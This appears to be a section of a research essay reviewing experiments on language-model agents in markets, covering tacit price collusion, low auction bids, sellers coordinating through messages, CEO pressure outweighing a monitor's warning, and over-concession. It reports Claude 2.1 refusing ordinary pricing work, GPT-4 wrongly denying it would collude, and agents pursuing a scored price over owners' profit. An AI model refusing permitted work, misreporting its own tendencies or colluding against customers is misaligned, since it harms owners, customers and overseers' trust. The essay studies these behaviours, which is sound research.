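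In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons at length before answering. With the profit prompt, it charged 1.79 on average, still well above the competitive level, and each firm earned 27.2, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly profits. They note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

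An owner can't rule out collusion just by asking the model. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it answered no. Riemer and colleagues' experiments with instructions not to collude also support this conclusion.

### Low bids in an auction

Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour among bidders. They had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same known amount to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's value, leaving the bidders with no profit.

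As with pricing, the result depended on the prompt. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the item's value. Each earned an average of 11.5% of that value per auction, which left the seller with about 77%. Agents told instead that higher bids are more likely to win earned only 0.6% each, and the seller received nearly the full value.

The seller lost much less than in our three-bidder auction, where bidders who universalized over one another left the seller with less than 2% of its competitive revenue. But the seller lost revenue here even though no bidder asked what all bidders should do. From the bids alone, we couldn't tell whether the agents were universalizing, avoiding a bidding war, or following a hint in the prompt.

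### When sellers can talk to each other

In both of these experiments, a formula or a fixed value represents the other side of the market. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for the buyers as well as the sellers. Five buyers and five sellers trade metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot is worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price is 90, halfway between the two. Agents post offers, and when a buyer's offer is at least as high as a seller's, they trade at the midpoint of their offers.

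The researchers let the sellers exchange messages in only some sessions. In those sessions, the sellers' written reasoning showed more coordination, and their asking prices were higher and closer together. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. Fish and colleagues showed that language models can collude without talking, but collusion of this kind seems harder to sustain with ten traders and active buyers.

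Sellers charged more on average when they could exchange messages (90.5, against 87.7 without), but their total profit was lower, at about 451 against 613. Dividing profit by the gain per lot suggests that they sold roughly 43 lots with messages and 79 without. On that estimate, the buyers were worse off too, because a sale at almost any price between 80 and 100 would have benefited both sides. Profits varied a lot between sessions, so the sellers' loss may be partly chance. Still, an agent that holds out for a higher price can hurt its owner as well as the customer if the buyers hold out too.

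Pressure from a boss had a similar effect. In a message from the "CEO", Agrawal and colleagues told sellers that management tracked their average selling price and would shut them down if their margins weren't healthy. The average price rose to 96.3, but total profit was only 378. The agents seem to have pursued the price they were being scored on and sacrificed the profit their owners presumably wanted.

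The researchers also told the sellers that a monitor was reading their messages and that they could lose their trading licences for colluding. This brought the average price down to 86.2. But when the sellers received both the warning and the CEO's message, the price was 96.2, almost the same as with the CEO's message alone. The demand for higher margins seems to have overridden the threat. That is a problem for a designer who hopes to tell agents to compete lawfully and leave the rest to them.

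Sellers that can communicate by means other than prices may also use those means to collude. Fish and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, in which language models did so.

### Agents that concede too much

Some agents have the opposite fault and accept less money than they could have earned for their owners. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more willing to lower their asking prices to make a sale than those running on GPT-4.1. The Claude sellers' average price was 88.6, compared with 91.4 for the GPT-4.1 sellers, and they earned 536 in total, compared with 603.

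The buyers probably gained much more than the 67 the owners lost. Using the same rough method as before, we estimate that the Claude sellers sold about 62 lots and the GPT-4.1 sellers about 53. That would leave the buyers around 250 better off, because they paid less and bought more. So the concession wasn't wasted, although the owners hadn't asked their agents to be generous and might object to the loss. The profits again varied too much between sessions for us to be confident that the Claude sellers earned less.

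The highest seller profit in this comparison, 638, came in a market with three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers. The average price was 89.4, slightly below the competitive price, so mixing models didn't harm the sellers' owners here, and buyers still got a good price. This gives some support to choosing agents from different developers to make collusion harder. But the result could be chance, and Agrawal and colleagues found that mixed groups weren't always less prone to collude than groups running on one model.

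Buyers' agents can also be too generous. Zhu and colleagues (2025), cited by Lu and colleagues, found that language models overpaid in negotiations. Overpaying doesn't show that an agent was thinking about what everyone should do. It might have misjudged the seller's limit, given in to pressure, or been too keen to agree. Similarly, GPT-4o tends to return cooperation when cooperating loses more than it gains, which can look principled without being based on what everyone should do.

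An agent can also fail its owner by refusing to work. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested whether several models could set prices for a single seller with no competitors. In two of three runs, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 stopped within the first few rounds. In one refusal, it said that advising on prices could "take advantage of consumers". This is the clearest case in these experiments of an agent considering the other side of the market. But it didn't compare prices or propose a fairer one, so its owner had no price and its customers gained nothing.

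### Reasoning models cooperate less

Lu and colleagues also gave their three games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2025 that reason before they answer. Both were almost perfectly selfish. As first mover in the prisoner's dilemma, o3-mini cooperated 1% of the time and o4-mini 2%. They almost never invested in the trust game or offered an equal split in the ultimatum game. They accepted every ultimatum offer, because even a poor one was worth more than nothing.

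Such agents wouldn't waste their owner's money the way GPT-4o did, but they would probably overfish a shared lake. A group of them would need enforceable limits, or enough future interactions for restraint to benefit each of them.

GPT-5.2's high prices give us reason to doubt that selfish reasoning models would compete hard as sellers. The prisoner's dilemmas ended after a single exchange, so the other player couldn't retaliate against a defector, whereas a seller that cuts its price will face the same rival again. These are different models in different experiments, so we can't say that o3-mini would have colluded. But an agent that defects in a single game could still keep prices high over 300 rounds, so a designer shouldn't rely on its selfishness to protect customers.

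### An experiment that varies the group

None of these three experiments tests the same agent imagining different groups. Lu and colleagues' moral training always refers to both players, and Fish and colleagues' prompts don't ask the agent to imagine any group. Agrawal and colleagues varied the sellers' models, the pressure on them and whether they could talk, but not whose behaviour the sellers imagined changing.

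A direct test would keep the duopoly the same and change one sentence in the sellers' prompt. One version would ask the agent what would happen if every seller priced the same way. Another would ask it to imagine having an equal chance of being either owner or any of the customers, with both sellers following the same pricing rule. A third would tell the agent that its rival runs a different program, and ask it to imagine only sellers running its own. A control version would use a sentence of similar length that mentions no group. If agents followed the instructions fully, they would charge 1.925 in the first version, 1.00 in the second and 1.473 in the third. If they gave equal weight to the instruction and to their owner's actual profit, the prices would be about 1.71, 1.44 and 1.47.

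The last two are so close that a small experiment couldn't tell them apart. Three runs per version would be too few, because an apparently harmless change of wording moved Lu and colleagues' prices by 0.20 or more. The researchers should therefore try several phrasings for each group and compare the differences between groups with the differences between phrasings.

They should also start with a single round, leaving repeated rounds for later, and tell the agents how many units they would sell at each pair of prices. Otherwise an agent might price high for fear of retaliation, or low because it didn't know what customers would pay. In the second version, it would also help to ask each agent, after it had chosen a price, to list everyone whose gains and losses it had considered. If an agent left out the customers but still charged close to 1.00, judging it by price alone would give it too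 much credit.
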